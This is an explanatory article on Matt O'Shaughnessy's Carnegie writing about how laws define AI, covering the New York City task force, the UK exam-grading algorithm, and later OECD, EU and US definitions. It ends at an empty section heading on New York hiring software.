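# Matt O'Shaughnessy's Carnegie writing on defining AI for regulation and on US risk frameworks

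## Who is Matt O'Shaughnessy, and what did he write at Carnegie?

Matt O'Shaughnessy is a machine-learning researcher who moved into public policy. In July 2022 he became a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he wrote about how governments might regulate artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known piece there, *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022), discusses which systems count as AI, a question lawmakers have to settle before they can write any rule. In 2023 he co-wrote two articles that discuss the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its place in a rather fragmented US approach.

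### From engineering to policy

O'Shaughnessy earned all three of his degrees at Georgia Tech, finishing a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in 2021. Much of the research on his CV is in signal processing, the mathematics of recovering information from limited measurements. In 2020 he and four colleagues presented a paper that bears directly on his later work, "Generative Causal Explanations of Black-Box Classifiers," at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam. It is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. In 2021 the same five people applied for a patent on methods for explaining such systems.

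His policy work started before Carnegie, when he joined the AI Policy Committee of IEEE-USA, the US arm of the engineers' professional body, in 2020. He became the committee's vice chair in 2022. He also co-chaired its subcommittee on the democratic use of AI, a theme in most of his later writing.

### His policy writing, 2022 and 2023

Between October 2022 and September 2023 O'Shaughnessy published eight pieces on AI policy, two of them with a co-author:

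- 6 October 2022, Carnegie: the commentary on definitions, where O'Shaughnessy argued that no single definition of AI can serve every law.
- 24 January 2023, The Hill: an op-ed, "Building AI with 'Democratic Values' Starts With Defining Our Own". The thesis is in the title: a country has to say what its values are before it can build them into AI.
- 6 February 2023: a research paper, *Five Policy Uses of Algorithmic Explainability* (2023), on what laws and regulators do with explanations of algorithms.
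- 14 February 2023, Carnegie, with Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI: *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), a comparison of the EU's single broad law with China's series of narrow ones.
- 26 April 2023, Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security: *Challenges of Implementing AI With "Democratic Values"* (2023), on why disclosure alone does little for democracy.
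- 3 May 2023, Carnegie, with Hadrien Pouget as first author: *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI* (2023), which describes US policy as a mosaic of agency actions and narrow statutes.
- 16 May 2023, Carnegie: *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (2023), on China's draft rules for generative AI.
- 14 September 2023, Carnegie: *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), a warning that fear of AI far beyond human ability could crowd out more certain problems.

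The views in these publications belong to O'Shaughnessy and his co-authors, not to Carnegie. The think tank attaches a notice to its publications saying that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues".

The superintelligence commentary is his latest piece for Carnegie. A revised version of the research paper *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), dated the same day, still lists Carnegie as his affiliation, so he probably left after mid-September 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *Matt O'Shaughnessy* page confirms that he has left but gives no date.

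He later joined the US State Department. The OECD's *Matthew O'Shaughnessy* page lists him as an AI Policy Fellow in the department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, working on the human rights implications of emerging technologies. The page is undated, so he may have since left. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and EU lawmakers based their definition of AI on the OECD's. O'Shaughnessy sat on its expert groups on AI incidents, on AI risk and accountability, and on AI, data and privacy.

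### Who can use transparency?

The research paper and the Lawfare essay are related. Explainability, as machine-learning researchers use the word, means producing reasons for a system's output. Transparency is broader and can mean publishing the code, the training data, or just the fact that an agency uses an algorithm. Both ideas have wide support. A 2019 survey found one or the other in 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents.

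O'Shaughnessy studied how policymakers use these ideas in five cases, drawing on policy records, existing literature and interviews. The cases were the US law on explaining credit decisions, US guidance on the models that banks use, a Colorado law on discrimination in insurance, an EU proposal on liability for AI, and an Idaho law on pretrial risk assessment. Pretrial risk assessment tools estimate whether an accused person will commit a new crime or miss a court date if a judge releases them before trial.

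Idaho's 2019 bill originally banned any tool that was not "free from bias". A computer science professor explained to lawmakers that definitions of fairness conflict with each other, and another witness asked who would check the tools and who would pay. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Lawmakers then dropped the ban but kept the requirement to open all documents and data to public inspection, and the bill passed almost unanimously, even though legislators did not agree that there was a problem.

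But disclosure helps only if someone has the time and skill to use it. About three and a half years later, O'Shaughnessy found one national organisation that had cited the law to obtain records, and the Idaho groups he consulted had no ongoing work dedicated to these tools.

He concludes that, in general, explanation techniques developed by researchers rarely suit legal use. Understaffed regulators cannot evaluate them, they seldom give the clear pass or fail that a legal test needs, and they explain only a small part of a large system. He chose his five cases for variety, so they are not evidence of how common these obstacles are. But he had helped to invent a technique of this kind, and had no obvious reason to understate its value.

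In Lawfare, O'Shaughnessy focused on two questions about any transparency rule, who it is for and what purpose it serves. He compared two inventories of algorithms, both of which count as transparency. The American one lets the public monitor the federal government, since anyone may read it and it covers only the government's own systems. China's covers companies' systems and reserves much of its information for officials, which lets the state monitor companies. He also likened releasing technical details to an aircraft maker publishing its blueprints and expecting passengers to check whether the plane is safe to fly. He recommended money and technical staff for regulators, civil rights offices and watchdog groups, but did not estimate the cost.

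### China's draft rules for generative AI

Three weeks later he made a similar argument about a whole regulation. In April 2023 China's internet regulator had published draft rules for generative AI, systems such as chatbots that produce new text or images. O'Shaughnessy pointed out that a Western civil liberties group might have asked for much of the draft. It would have stopped companies from profiling users by their activity, banned discriminatory output, and let people complain when a system infringed their privacy or likeness. It also required content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and prohibited anything that contributed to "subversion of state power". The draft applied only to companies, not to the government's own use of AI.

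The principles that Western governments promote as democratic can serve an authoritarian state equally well. O'Shaughnessy noted the overlap with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a set of non-binding principles that the Biden White House published in October 2022. He thought the difference would be in enforcement, meaning which institutions apply the principles and who oversees them. He wanted democracies to let the public see how regulators use their discretion, and to write rules that cover government systems as well as private ones.

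The commentary also discusses the draft's wording. The draft was about 2,300 characters long and left terms such as "discriminatory" and "true and accurate" undefined. No developer could have met its demands literally, because a chatbot reproduces statistical patterns from a body of text too large for its engineers to inspect, and they cannot guarantee that it will never produce a false or bigoted sentence. A strict reading would have come close to banning the technology, while a loose one would have allowed content that the government wanted to stop. The vague wording left that choice to the regulator, which gave it a great deal of power over companies.

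O'Shaughnessy also took the severity of the draft rules as a sign that Beijing did not share the view of many in Washington that restraining AI would be a strategic blunder. That conclusion has held up less well, because the final rules, which took effect in August 2023, were softer. The draft required accuracy, while the final rules required providers only to take effective measures to improve it. He described the trade-off between control and deployment correctly, but Beijing gave more weight to deployment than he had inferred from the draft.

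### What a definition does in a law

Changing only the definition of AI in a law can change who must comply. Suppose a law requires every employer that screens job applicants with "an AI system" to pay for a yearly audit. If the definition covers only systems that learn from large datasets, an employer that ranks applicants with a simple points formula doesn't have to pay for an audit, and the applicants it rejects get no protection. If the definition covers any automated calculation, the requirement applies to almost every employer with a computer. Other clauses, such as exemptions for small firms, also help set the law's scope, meaning the systems and uses it applies to, but a system outside the definition isn't covered at all.

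Somebody then has to interpret the words. In the United States, Congress often left that to federal agencies, which could update their reading as technology changed. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for policymakers, says this became harder after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling. The ruling overturned the "Chevron doctrine", under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital concludes that Congress can no longer leave the job of defining terms to agencies. This goes a little too far, because Congress can still expressly delegate that power, but agencies can no longer be sure that a court will accept their reading of a vague term.

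### Machine learning and classical algorithms

Most of the hard cases in defining AI lie near the line between machine learning and older methods. One Idaho county assessed defendants with a classical algorithm, a questionnaire of eight equally weighted questions. A person can write the whole procedure on a card, and a defendant can check the sum. In machine learning, engineers give a program many past examples instead of writing the rule themselves, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs fit the examples.

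Classical algorithms can use data, as machine learning does. Statisticians have fitted formulas to data for generations, and many of those formulas count as classical. The difference is how well a human can follow the result. A traditional statistical formula may have a dozen weights, and each one means something, such as how much a missed payment lowers a credit score. GPT-3, the language model that O'Shaughnessy used as his extreme case in 2022, has billions of parameters, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them one by one. He called such systems "complex", by which he chiefly meant deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most recent advances. Researchers tend to say "machine learning" where policy documents say "AI", which adds to the confusion.

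A simple scoring system can also be unfair. If the answers to its questions correlate with race, its scores will differ between racial groups. Some of the Idaho lawmakers could not see how eight questions that never mentioned race could be racially biased.

### Binding law and voluntary guidance

What a document covers doesn't determine whether anyone has to obey it, and two of the cases in O'Shaughnessy's paper show this within a single industry. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its detailed rules require a US lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons, which must be the factors it actually used. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, can take action against lenders that fail to do so. In May 2022 it warned lenders that they could not use the excuse that their technology was too complicated to explain.

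Banks also work with SR 11-7, which US financial regulators issued in 2011. To keep models from doing damage, its 21 pages advise banks to record a model's assumptions, test it in several ways, and give independent staff enough standing to challenge it. SR 11-7 sets no fixed test, and regulators expect more of a large bank than of a small one. It is voluntary guidance, or "soft law". It can go into more technical detail than legislation could, because nothing in it has to work as a hard requirement for everybody. O'Shaughnessy thought this approach most promising where companies and regulators want roughly the same thing, as some say they do in banking, and less so where they are at odds.

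The boundary is blurry in practice. Lawyers have argued over whether SR 11-7 formally counts as a "rule", and regulators can interpret binding law more or less strictly. Under the first Trump administration, the same Bureau had stressed the flexibility of the credit rules and shielded one company from enforcement while it experimented with new data. Biden's appointees introduced the stricter reading.

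### The policy scene in autumn 2022

When O'Shaughnessy published his commentary on definitions, almost nothing in AI regulation was both finished and binding. The EU's AI Act, meant to cover nearly all uses of AI, was still a draft, and its definition of AI was still changing. The European Commission had proposed its AI liability directive only the month before. NIST was still working on the AI RMF, which it published in January 2023. The Blueprint came out the same month as the commentary.

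OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT either when O'Shaughnessy wrote in October 2022, and his examples of generative AI were computer-made artwork and deepfakes. ChatGPT came out that November. A year later, The Hill's opinion article *Either the law will govern AI, or AI will govern the law* (2023) credited it with making the public aware that an age of AI had arrived.

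## Why did he think AI is hard to define in law, and what did he advise?

O'Shaughnessy thought AI is hard to define in law because lawmakers face two awkward choices. They must decide whether to describe it by comparison with people or by its technical traits, and whether to cover only complex modern systems or simple older methods too. He advised them to leave out a definition where a law can work without one, and otherwise to write a broad law and let specialist agencies supply the detail. His two main examples were a New York City task force that stalled over the definition and a British exam-grading algorithm that caused an uproar despite being simple.

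### The New York task force

In December 2017 the New York City Council voted to set up a task force on "automated decision systems", the software that helps city agencies make decisions such as assigning school places. By O'Shaughnessy's account, the group got stuck on what the term covered. A city agency complained at a hearing that the task force's definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, he wrote, the task force had narrowed its ambitions to defining which systems need oversight.

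He was right that the group got stuck on the definition. Richardson (2019) recounts in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a history of the episode by its critics, that members made the definition an early priority in the summer of 2018 and spent most of the following autumn and winter on it. In April 2019 the chair told the council that members were still working on it, according to City & State's *Automated Decision Systems under study* (2019).

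But the council, not the task force, had written the definition into the law. It covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or help people make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) complained about this wording in its final report. Read literally, it might apply to an employee who types figures into a spreadsheet, adds them up and looks at the total. Some members wanted to keep the broad wording so that it would cover every important tool. Others feared that the city would waste its attention on trivial ones. The members considered alternatives for months but never agreed on one.

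O'Shaughnessy also overstated how much the group had scaled back its ambitions. It recommended a central office to oversee these systems, an online portal for questions from the public, and a process for checking whether a system harms some groups more than others. It proposed criteria, instead of a definition, for deciding which systems to look at first, such as whether a system uses personal information, how easily someone can explain it, and how much it could affect a person's liberty or finances. Members admitted they had sometimes settled for general wording to reach agreement.

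Richardson's history suggests that the task force also stalled because the city would not disclose what software it used. At the April hearing, the chairs conceded that the group had not yet examined any New York systems, although its outside members had asked repeatedly. It eventually reviewed four. Richardson edited the history for the AI Now Institute, whose co-founder was one of those outside members, so it is hardly neutral. But the official report supports part of it. Some members had resisted looking at examples, partly because they could not tell which tools met the vague definition, even though examples might have helped the group improve it.

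MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes one outside member who denied that the broad definition was an obstacle at all. On this view, whether a spreadsheet counts as an automated decision system depends on what the agency uses it for. That seems sensible to me, since a spreadsheet that ranks families for housing can harm people, unlike one that tracks printer paper.

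The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published recommendations that would have had agencies publicly list the trivial systems they excluded, such as short-lived Excel formulas, and give reasons that the public could challenge.

A later council bill on reporting these systems took a blunter approach and excluded calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets by name, according to the civic technology group BetaNYC (2021). It also excluded internal management tools, but only if they do not materially affect the public's rights or interests. That condition does not seem to apply to spreadsheets, so an agency could apparently run an important formula in Excel and never report it.

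### Human terms or technical ones

A human-based definition describes AI by analogy with human intelligence. O'Shaughnessy's example came from a US Defense Department strategy, which defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A capability-based definition lists technical traits instead. The OECD's 2019 definition covered a "machine-based system" that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet goals that people set.

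A definition based on human intelligence stays current as technology changes because it does not mention any particular technique. O'Shaughnessy thought it also draws regulators' attention to the setting in which people use a system and to those it affects. But it is imprecise. A company cannot easily tell whether its product does something that "normally" requires intelligence, and the answer changes as people get used to machines doing it. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," as complaining, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

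If a law defines AI by a list of capabilities, a company can check its product against the list. O'Shaughnessy valued that certainty, both for innovation and for the rule of law, but he warned that such lists soon go out of date. The EU's draft AI Act covered systems that generate "content", but the slightly older OECD definition it was based on listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions. A program that paints a picture arguably produces none of these. The older wording may still have covered chatbots, since they write by predicting the next word, but the OECD added "content" in 2023.

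### Complex systems or simple ones too

O'Shaughnessy accepted that complex AI systems bring problems of their own. They can fail without warning in conditions absent from their training data, as when a self-driving car meets an object it does not recognise. Often nobody can explain their reasoning in terms a user could follow. A law that covers only these systems is also easier to enforce and to obey. But he objected that simple methods can do the same kind of harm when they rely on historical data, citing the British grading algorithm as an example.

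In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to arrange grades without them, including for A levels, which universities use to select students. Ofqual described its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each subject, teachers ranked their students and submitted the grade they thought each would have got. Ofqual found these grades too generous overall, as they would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. For most classes, it therefore kept the teachers' ranking but replaced their grades.

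The calculation started from the school's own recent results in the subject and adjusted them for the strength of the new class. For each grade, the formula was:

predicted share = past share + r × (q − p)

Here q is the share of this year's students who would reach that grade or better if they followed the national pattern for people with their earlier exam results, and p is the same figure for the school's past students. The last term, r, shrinks the adjustment when many of the school's students are missing earlier results.

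In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past students had earned a B or better. The expected shares were 43.7% for the new class and 38.3% for past classes, and r was 0.89, so the prediction rose to 47.5%. The class had 35 students, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got a B or better and the eighteenth got a C, whatever grades the teachers had suggested. Finally, Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries to fit national predictions. Where a class was too small for reliable statistics, Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight or used them alone.

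Of 718,276 A-level grades, the process lowered 39.1%, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by a single grade. After protests, students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. O'Shaughnessy noted that senior civil servants resigned.

The formula used no deep learning, and a patient person could do one school's calculations by hand. But it tied students' grades to their school's past results. If nobody at the school had earned an A* in recent years, the formula predicted none for the new class either, unless that class had stronger earlier results than previous classes. A brilliant student in an otherwise ordinary class could therefore get too low a grade.

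O'Shaughnessy wrote that Ofqual's algorithm had the same bias problems as complex ones. The official figures only partly support this. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. In its *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), the reductions at A and A* were larger for better-off students, while those at lower grades were larger for poorer students. These averages cannot show whether the process treated an unusual student fairly. The rule for small classes also helped some subjects far more than others. Results at grade A or above were 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in mathematics. The case is therefore better evidence of unfairness to individuals than of discrimination between social groups, but it shows that a simple method can affect people across a whole country.

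### Are these really two separate choices?

In principle, a drafter could combine either vocabulary with either scope, but O'Shaughnessy's examples suggest that the vocabulary determines much of the scope. The table applies the two definitions to three systems. Its results are interpretations of the wording, and no court has ruled on them.

| System | Defense Department | OECD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
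| Spreadsheet that adds up a column | Probably not covered | Covered only if the total counts as a prediction, recommendation or decision |
| UK grading algorithm | Unclear | Covered |
| Image generator | Covered | Arguably not covered |

The grading algorithm easily fits the OECD wording, since it was a machine-based system that predicted grades and, for most students, decided them. Whether it fits the Defense Department wording depends on how one describes the task. Judging what a student deserves normally takes a teacher or an examiner, but adjusting a school's past results by a formula does not, and exam boards already used similar statistical predictions every year.

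This complicates O'Shaughnessy's recommendation that broad laws use a human-based definition that also covers classical algorithms. To be sure of covering the grading algorithm, a drafter would have to add a phrase like "including statistical methods", which is the technical language that human-based wording is supposed to avoid.

Krafft and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. They surveyed two groups of AI researchers (98 and 86 people) and compared their views with the definitions in published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Technical definitions covered more of the technology already in use, and those based on human comparison best fitted hypothetical future systems. Krafft and colleagues therefore worried that policymakers who relied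 on human comparisons would neglect present harms. In earlier research in Seattle, for example, city employees did not regard licence plate readers, or software that compares booking photos, as AI.

The surveyed researchers were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, but a second round of recruitment through personal contacts provided a check on the results. The survey's findings also weaken one of O'Shaughnessy's arguments. He cited the AI research community to show the advantages of human-based definitions, because loose wording had kept the field together as its methods changed. This is a good argument for vague wording but a weaker one for comparisons with humans, which the surveyed researchers did not favour.

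### What he advised

O'Shaughnessy's first suggestion was to leave AI undefined where precision is not essential. He pointed to an influential UNESCO document that focuses on the effects of AI systems and does not precisely define AI, so it should need fewer updates. Common law, which judges develop case by case, can also let the meaning of a term change over time, and legislators can help by stating a law's purpose. Legislators can instead make people liable for particular harms, whatever technology caused them.

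These options suit some problems better than others. UNESCO can use loose wording because its document is a recommendation, and nobody faces a fine for misreading it. Liability usually applies after the damage is done. In the grading case, students would have had to go to court over as many as 281,000 lowered grades, with university places at stake within weeks.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, goes further in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), arguing that laws should not use the term "AI" to set their scope because existing definitions do not meet the basic requirements of a legal definition. Schuett says lawmakers should instead decide which risks they want to reduce and then define the sources of those risks, such as a technical method, an application like facial recognition, or a capability. A law on automated exam grading would have covered Ofqual's algorithm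 without any argument about whether it was AI. But legislators would have had to anticipate the need for such a law, and few would have done so before the pandemic. O'Shaughnessy's broad definition is more useful against harms that nobody has foreseen.

Where a law does need a definition, he recommended a broad one in the statute and precise, capability-based ones in agencies' rules. Agencies can talk to the companies they regulate, address narrow problems and revise their rules faster than a legislature can. He saw the EU's draft AI Act as a version of this approach, since it sorted uses of AI into risk levels and set different duties for each. He thought this would work if officials could easily update the list of uses.

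He told regulators to start with a broad definition and narrow it only when they could not otherwise enforce the rules, or when they were targeting harms that only complex systems cause. He reasoned that people easily overlook the harm a simple algorithm does, because mathematics looks objective. The New York task force's criteria suggest that a city could keep a broad definition workable by concentrating on the systems that affect people most. Exempting a whole class of software, as the later bill did with spreadsheets, is simpler but also exempts dangerous uses.

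### Does delegation solve the problem?

New York had in effect already tried a version of his plan. The council passed a broad definition and asked a specialist body to decide which systems needed closer review. That body could not agree on a narrower definition, so it proposed that a new central office write guidelines and that each agency use them to pick out its own most important systems. This would have left the decision to the agencies whose software was under review.

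Delegation may still work in other cases. The task force had 20 volunteers with other jobs, and it could only advise. It couldn't make agencies disclose their systems, and several of those agencies had seats on it. A regulator with its own staff, legal powers and access to the software would have a better chance, and O'Shaughnessy's advice depends on such regulators existing.

The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling added a legal difficulty in the United States. If Congress adopted the Defense Department's wording and an agency published a precise interpretation of it, a company that disliked that interpretation could now ask a judge to decide the meaning afresh. Settling the definition in the statute, as Aspen Digital proposes, would give up the flexibility O'Shaughnessy wanted.

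If Congress instead expressly delegates the power to define the term to an agency, a judge checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. O'Shaughnessy, writing two years before the ruling, did not distinguish between granting this power and leaving a term vague. To adopt his plan in the US, Congress would now have to grant the power expressly and decide how far it extends. It would therefore face part of the argument about scope that he wanted to leave to agencies.

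## How was his advice received, and how have lawmakers defined AI since?

Published replies to O'Shaughnessy's advice on definitions are hard to find, and there is no evidence that it influenced a law. Lawmakers' definitions since then match his advice only in part. The EU and the US federal government mostly define AI by its technical traits, whereas he preferred to define it in human terms for broad laws. The EU also excludes some of the simple systems he wanted to cover. But he was right that technical definitions become outdated quickly.

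### Republished, but seldom answered

O'Shaughnessy's most widely republished piece was his February 2023 comparison of EU and Chinese rules, written with Sheehan. Competition Policy International, a publisher on competition law, reprinted it, and the payments news site PYMNTS carries the same text. The Boston Global Forum, a non-profit policy group, posted part of it and credited the original. Some editors evidently found the article useful, but the reprints don't show whether its argument is sound, and the article dealt more with broad and narrow laws than with definitions.

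The way drafters work may explain some of the silence. Aspen Digital talked to legislative staff for its 2026 handbook and found that they often copy definitions from earlier laws, whole or lightly edited, even when the new law has a quite different aim. The handbook traces almost all current and proposed definitions to four ancestors:

- a US defence act of 2018, named after Senator John McCain
- the OECD's 2019 recommendation
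- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 on automated decisions
- the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks

A drafter who copies one of these definitions also adopts its vocabulary and much of its scope. The handbook is meant to make those choices visible. In March 2026, Aspen Digital held a panel on it for staff from 11 congressional offices and committees.

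Some later work reaches similar conclusions to O'Shaughnessy's. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that policymakers designed their existing tools around predictive systems, and recommends regulating uses and impact. But lawyers had argued for years about whether to regulate technologies or their effects, so the resemblance isn't evidence of his influence.

### The OECD rewrites its definition

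The OECD approved its new definition of AI in November 2023, thirteen months after O'Shaughnessy pointed out that the old one arguably didn't cover image generators. Aspen Digital links the wider push for new wording to the release of ChatGPT.

Adding "content" was the simplest change. The 2019 text referred to human-defined objectives, while the new one refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". It also says that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and that systems vary in how much they adapt after deployment.

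Specialists disagree about whether this was an improvement. In *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) welcomes the addition of "content" but regrets the loss of "human-defined", which had made clear that people are responsible for what AI does. Custis, by contrast, argues in *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Aspen handbook, that people may not directly set every objective of an AI agent, and that the new wording seems to allow for this. In another chapter, the machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell objects that the revision borrows technical terms and uses them confusingly.

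The US federal definition did not change. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI reused the wording of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which closely follows the OECD's 2019 text and omits the word "content". Floridi thought that, strictly read, the order's definition therefore excluded much of generative AI. This mattered less because the order also defined generative AI separately. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the 2020 Act still stands. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the Act, argues that it can cover generative systems because they work by prediction, but he still wants Congress to add "content". Adding the word would be safer than waiting for a court to accept his argument.

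Aspen Digital notes that definitions of "automated decision systems" based on their part in important decisions needed no update after ChatGPT. That supports O'Shaughnessy's suggestion to focus on effects, but a law that uses such a definition may not cover a chatbot that writes propaganda, because the chatbot makes no decision about anyone.

### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The EU took three years to settle its definition of AI. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 covered software developed with any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning, logic-based systems, and statistical methods. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), AI specialists at a German technical university complained that this would count almost all existing and future software as AI. Floridi worried that makers of fridges or washing machines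 might keep their products stupid to stay outside the law.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the list. Its Article 3(1) follows the OECD's 2023 wording closely.

| Text | Techniques | Objectives | Mentions "content"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | None named | Human-defined | No |
| EU draft, 2021 | Attached list | Human-defined | Yes |
| US executive order, 2023 | None named | Human-defined | No |
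| OECD, 2023 | None named, but the system "infers" | Explicit or implicit | Yes |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | None named, but the system "infers" | Explicit or implicit | Yes |

The draft would have let the Commission update the list of techniques without new legislation, which is close to what O'Shaughnessy recommended. The final Act fixes the definition, and the Commission can only issue guidelines on what it means.

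Some lawmakers elsewhere still define AI in human terms. South Korea and Kazakhstan define it by its ability to imitate human thinking, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). The 2018 US defence act offers five alternative descriptions of AI, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". In a non-binding briefing paper, the California State Assembly describes AI as the mimicking of human intelligence, then treats automated decision systems and the most advanced models as separate problems, which is roughly the structure O'Shaughnessy had in mind.

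### Would the EU's definition cover the UK grading algorithm?

"Infers" now does most of the work of separating AI from ordinary software in the EU. The Act's preamble says that inference goes beyond "basic data processing", and that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that put four kinds of simple system outside the definition:

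- systems that speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or charting last month's sales
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that scores positions by hand-written rules
- simple prediction, such as forecasting a shop's sales from their past average

The guidelines also mention linear and logistic regression, two standard ways of fitting a formula to data, as examples under the first heading. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, so a broad reading of that passage would exempt some formulas that seriously affect people.

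The UK grading algorithm would probably have fallen outside the definition too if an EU country had used it. Officials wrote each step of the calculation themselves, and it started from a school's past results, much as the shop forecast starts from past sales. A student's lawyer could argue that it also used national data to estimate how earlier exam results relate to later grades, which is more than taking an average. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

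The Act treats exam grading as a high-risk use, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight, but only for AI systems. A formula that set grades for a whole country might therefore escape duties that a neural network marking one school's essays could face. O'Shaughnessy had advised regulators to start with a broad scope and narrow it only for a good reason. The Commission's exclusions make the law easier to enforce, but they depend on a system's method, regardless of how much harm it could do.

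### Has the EU's list been easy to update?

O'Shaughnessy thought the EU's approach would work if officials could easily update its list of uses. The Commission can add a high-risk use without a new law only if the use falls within an area already on the list, such as education, employment or policing, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. Adding a new area would require legislation.

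This power has hardly been tested, because the duties for high-risk uses do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since that month, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not change the definition in Article 3(1).

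The Omnibus also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The list of banned practices is separate from the high-risk list, and the Commission cannot add to the banned list alone, so the ban had to go through the full legislative process. That was slower, but there is a good case for leaving a step as serious as a ban to elected legislators.

Canada left more to later regulations. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was meant to govern "high-impact systems" but did not define them. Legal scholars objected, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* gives the missing definition as one reason the bill stalled and failed. It was not the only cause, since the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Still, legislators may be reluctant to pass a law when they cannot tell what it will cover, a difficulty O'Shaughnessy did not discuss.

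### A survey of 100 policies

The broadest survey of how governments define AI is legal scholar Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Weitzel collected 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, then sorted every word of their definitions into themes by hand. Of the 100 documents, 32 contained no definition, 42 mentioned a system's outputs, and 36 referred to a human attribute, usually intelligence.

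Those last two themes were the only pair with a negative correlation, meaning that drafters who compared AI with people were less likely to mention outputs. This supports O'Shaughnessy's distinction between human and technical vocabulary, although many definitions mix the two.

Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to cover a sundial. Some cover any "engineered" system, which includes a sundial because it is designed on scientific principles. Definitions that require inference arguably cover it too, since a sundial turns the angle of the sun into the time of day. A sensible court would not regulate sundials, but it would need a limit other than the literal meaning, and Weitzel doubts that "basic data processing" can provide one. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a machine following a few elementary steps can carry out any computation, given enough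 time and tape. On this view, a large language model also does basic data processing, but on a much larger scale.

Weitzel gathered the documents from news reports, tracking services, law firms and think tanks, so the counts do not come from a random sample. The search was for adopted policies, but the list includes bills from Canada and Brazil. Six of the 32 documents without a definition are Chinese, and many others are strategies or declarations that impose no duties. Leaving AI undefined may be sensible in such strategies and declarations, and O'Shaughnessy had recommended it where precision is not essential. New Zealand's charter on government algorithms, for instance, leaves "algorithm" undefined and focuses on algorithms that could do serious harm.

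Weitzel agrees with O'Shaughnessy that no single definition will serve every law, and concludes that drafters should fit the definition to the sector. For autonomous weapons, a definition that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow, because a developer who falls outside it could do terrible harm. For telemarketing, a narrow definition may be better, since a few extra nuisance calls matter less than the cost of compliance for every small app developer. O'Shaughnessy would have started with a broad definition in both cases.

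They also differ over whether to define AI in human terms. Weitzel objects that comparisons with people cover weak programs that merely seem human, such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a script of less than two pages. Such comparisons can also miss powerful systems whose abilities are unlike ours. To regulate the most powerful systems, Weitzel would use a different test, which is whether a system uses machine learning. That test is reasonable for this purpose, but it would exclude simple formulas like the UK's.

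Weitzel also warns that vague wording deters cautious companies and attracts reckless ones, who hope to exploit it. Weitzel's evidence is that private investment in European AI levelled off after the EU announced its AI Act, and that several companies held back products there. This evidence is weak because many things affect investment, and when Apple delayed its AI features in Europe in 2024, it blamed a different law, on competition in digital markets. The warning is still plausible, and it applies to O'Shaughnessy's plan in the period after a broad statute passes and before agency rules clarify it.

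### New York tries again with hiring software

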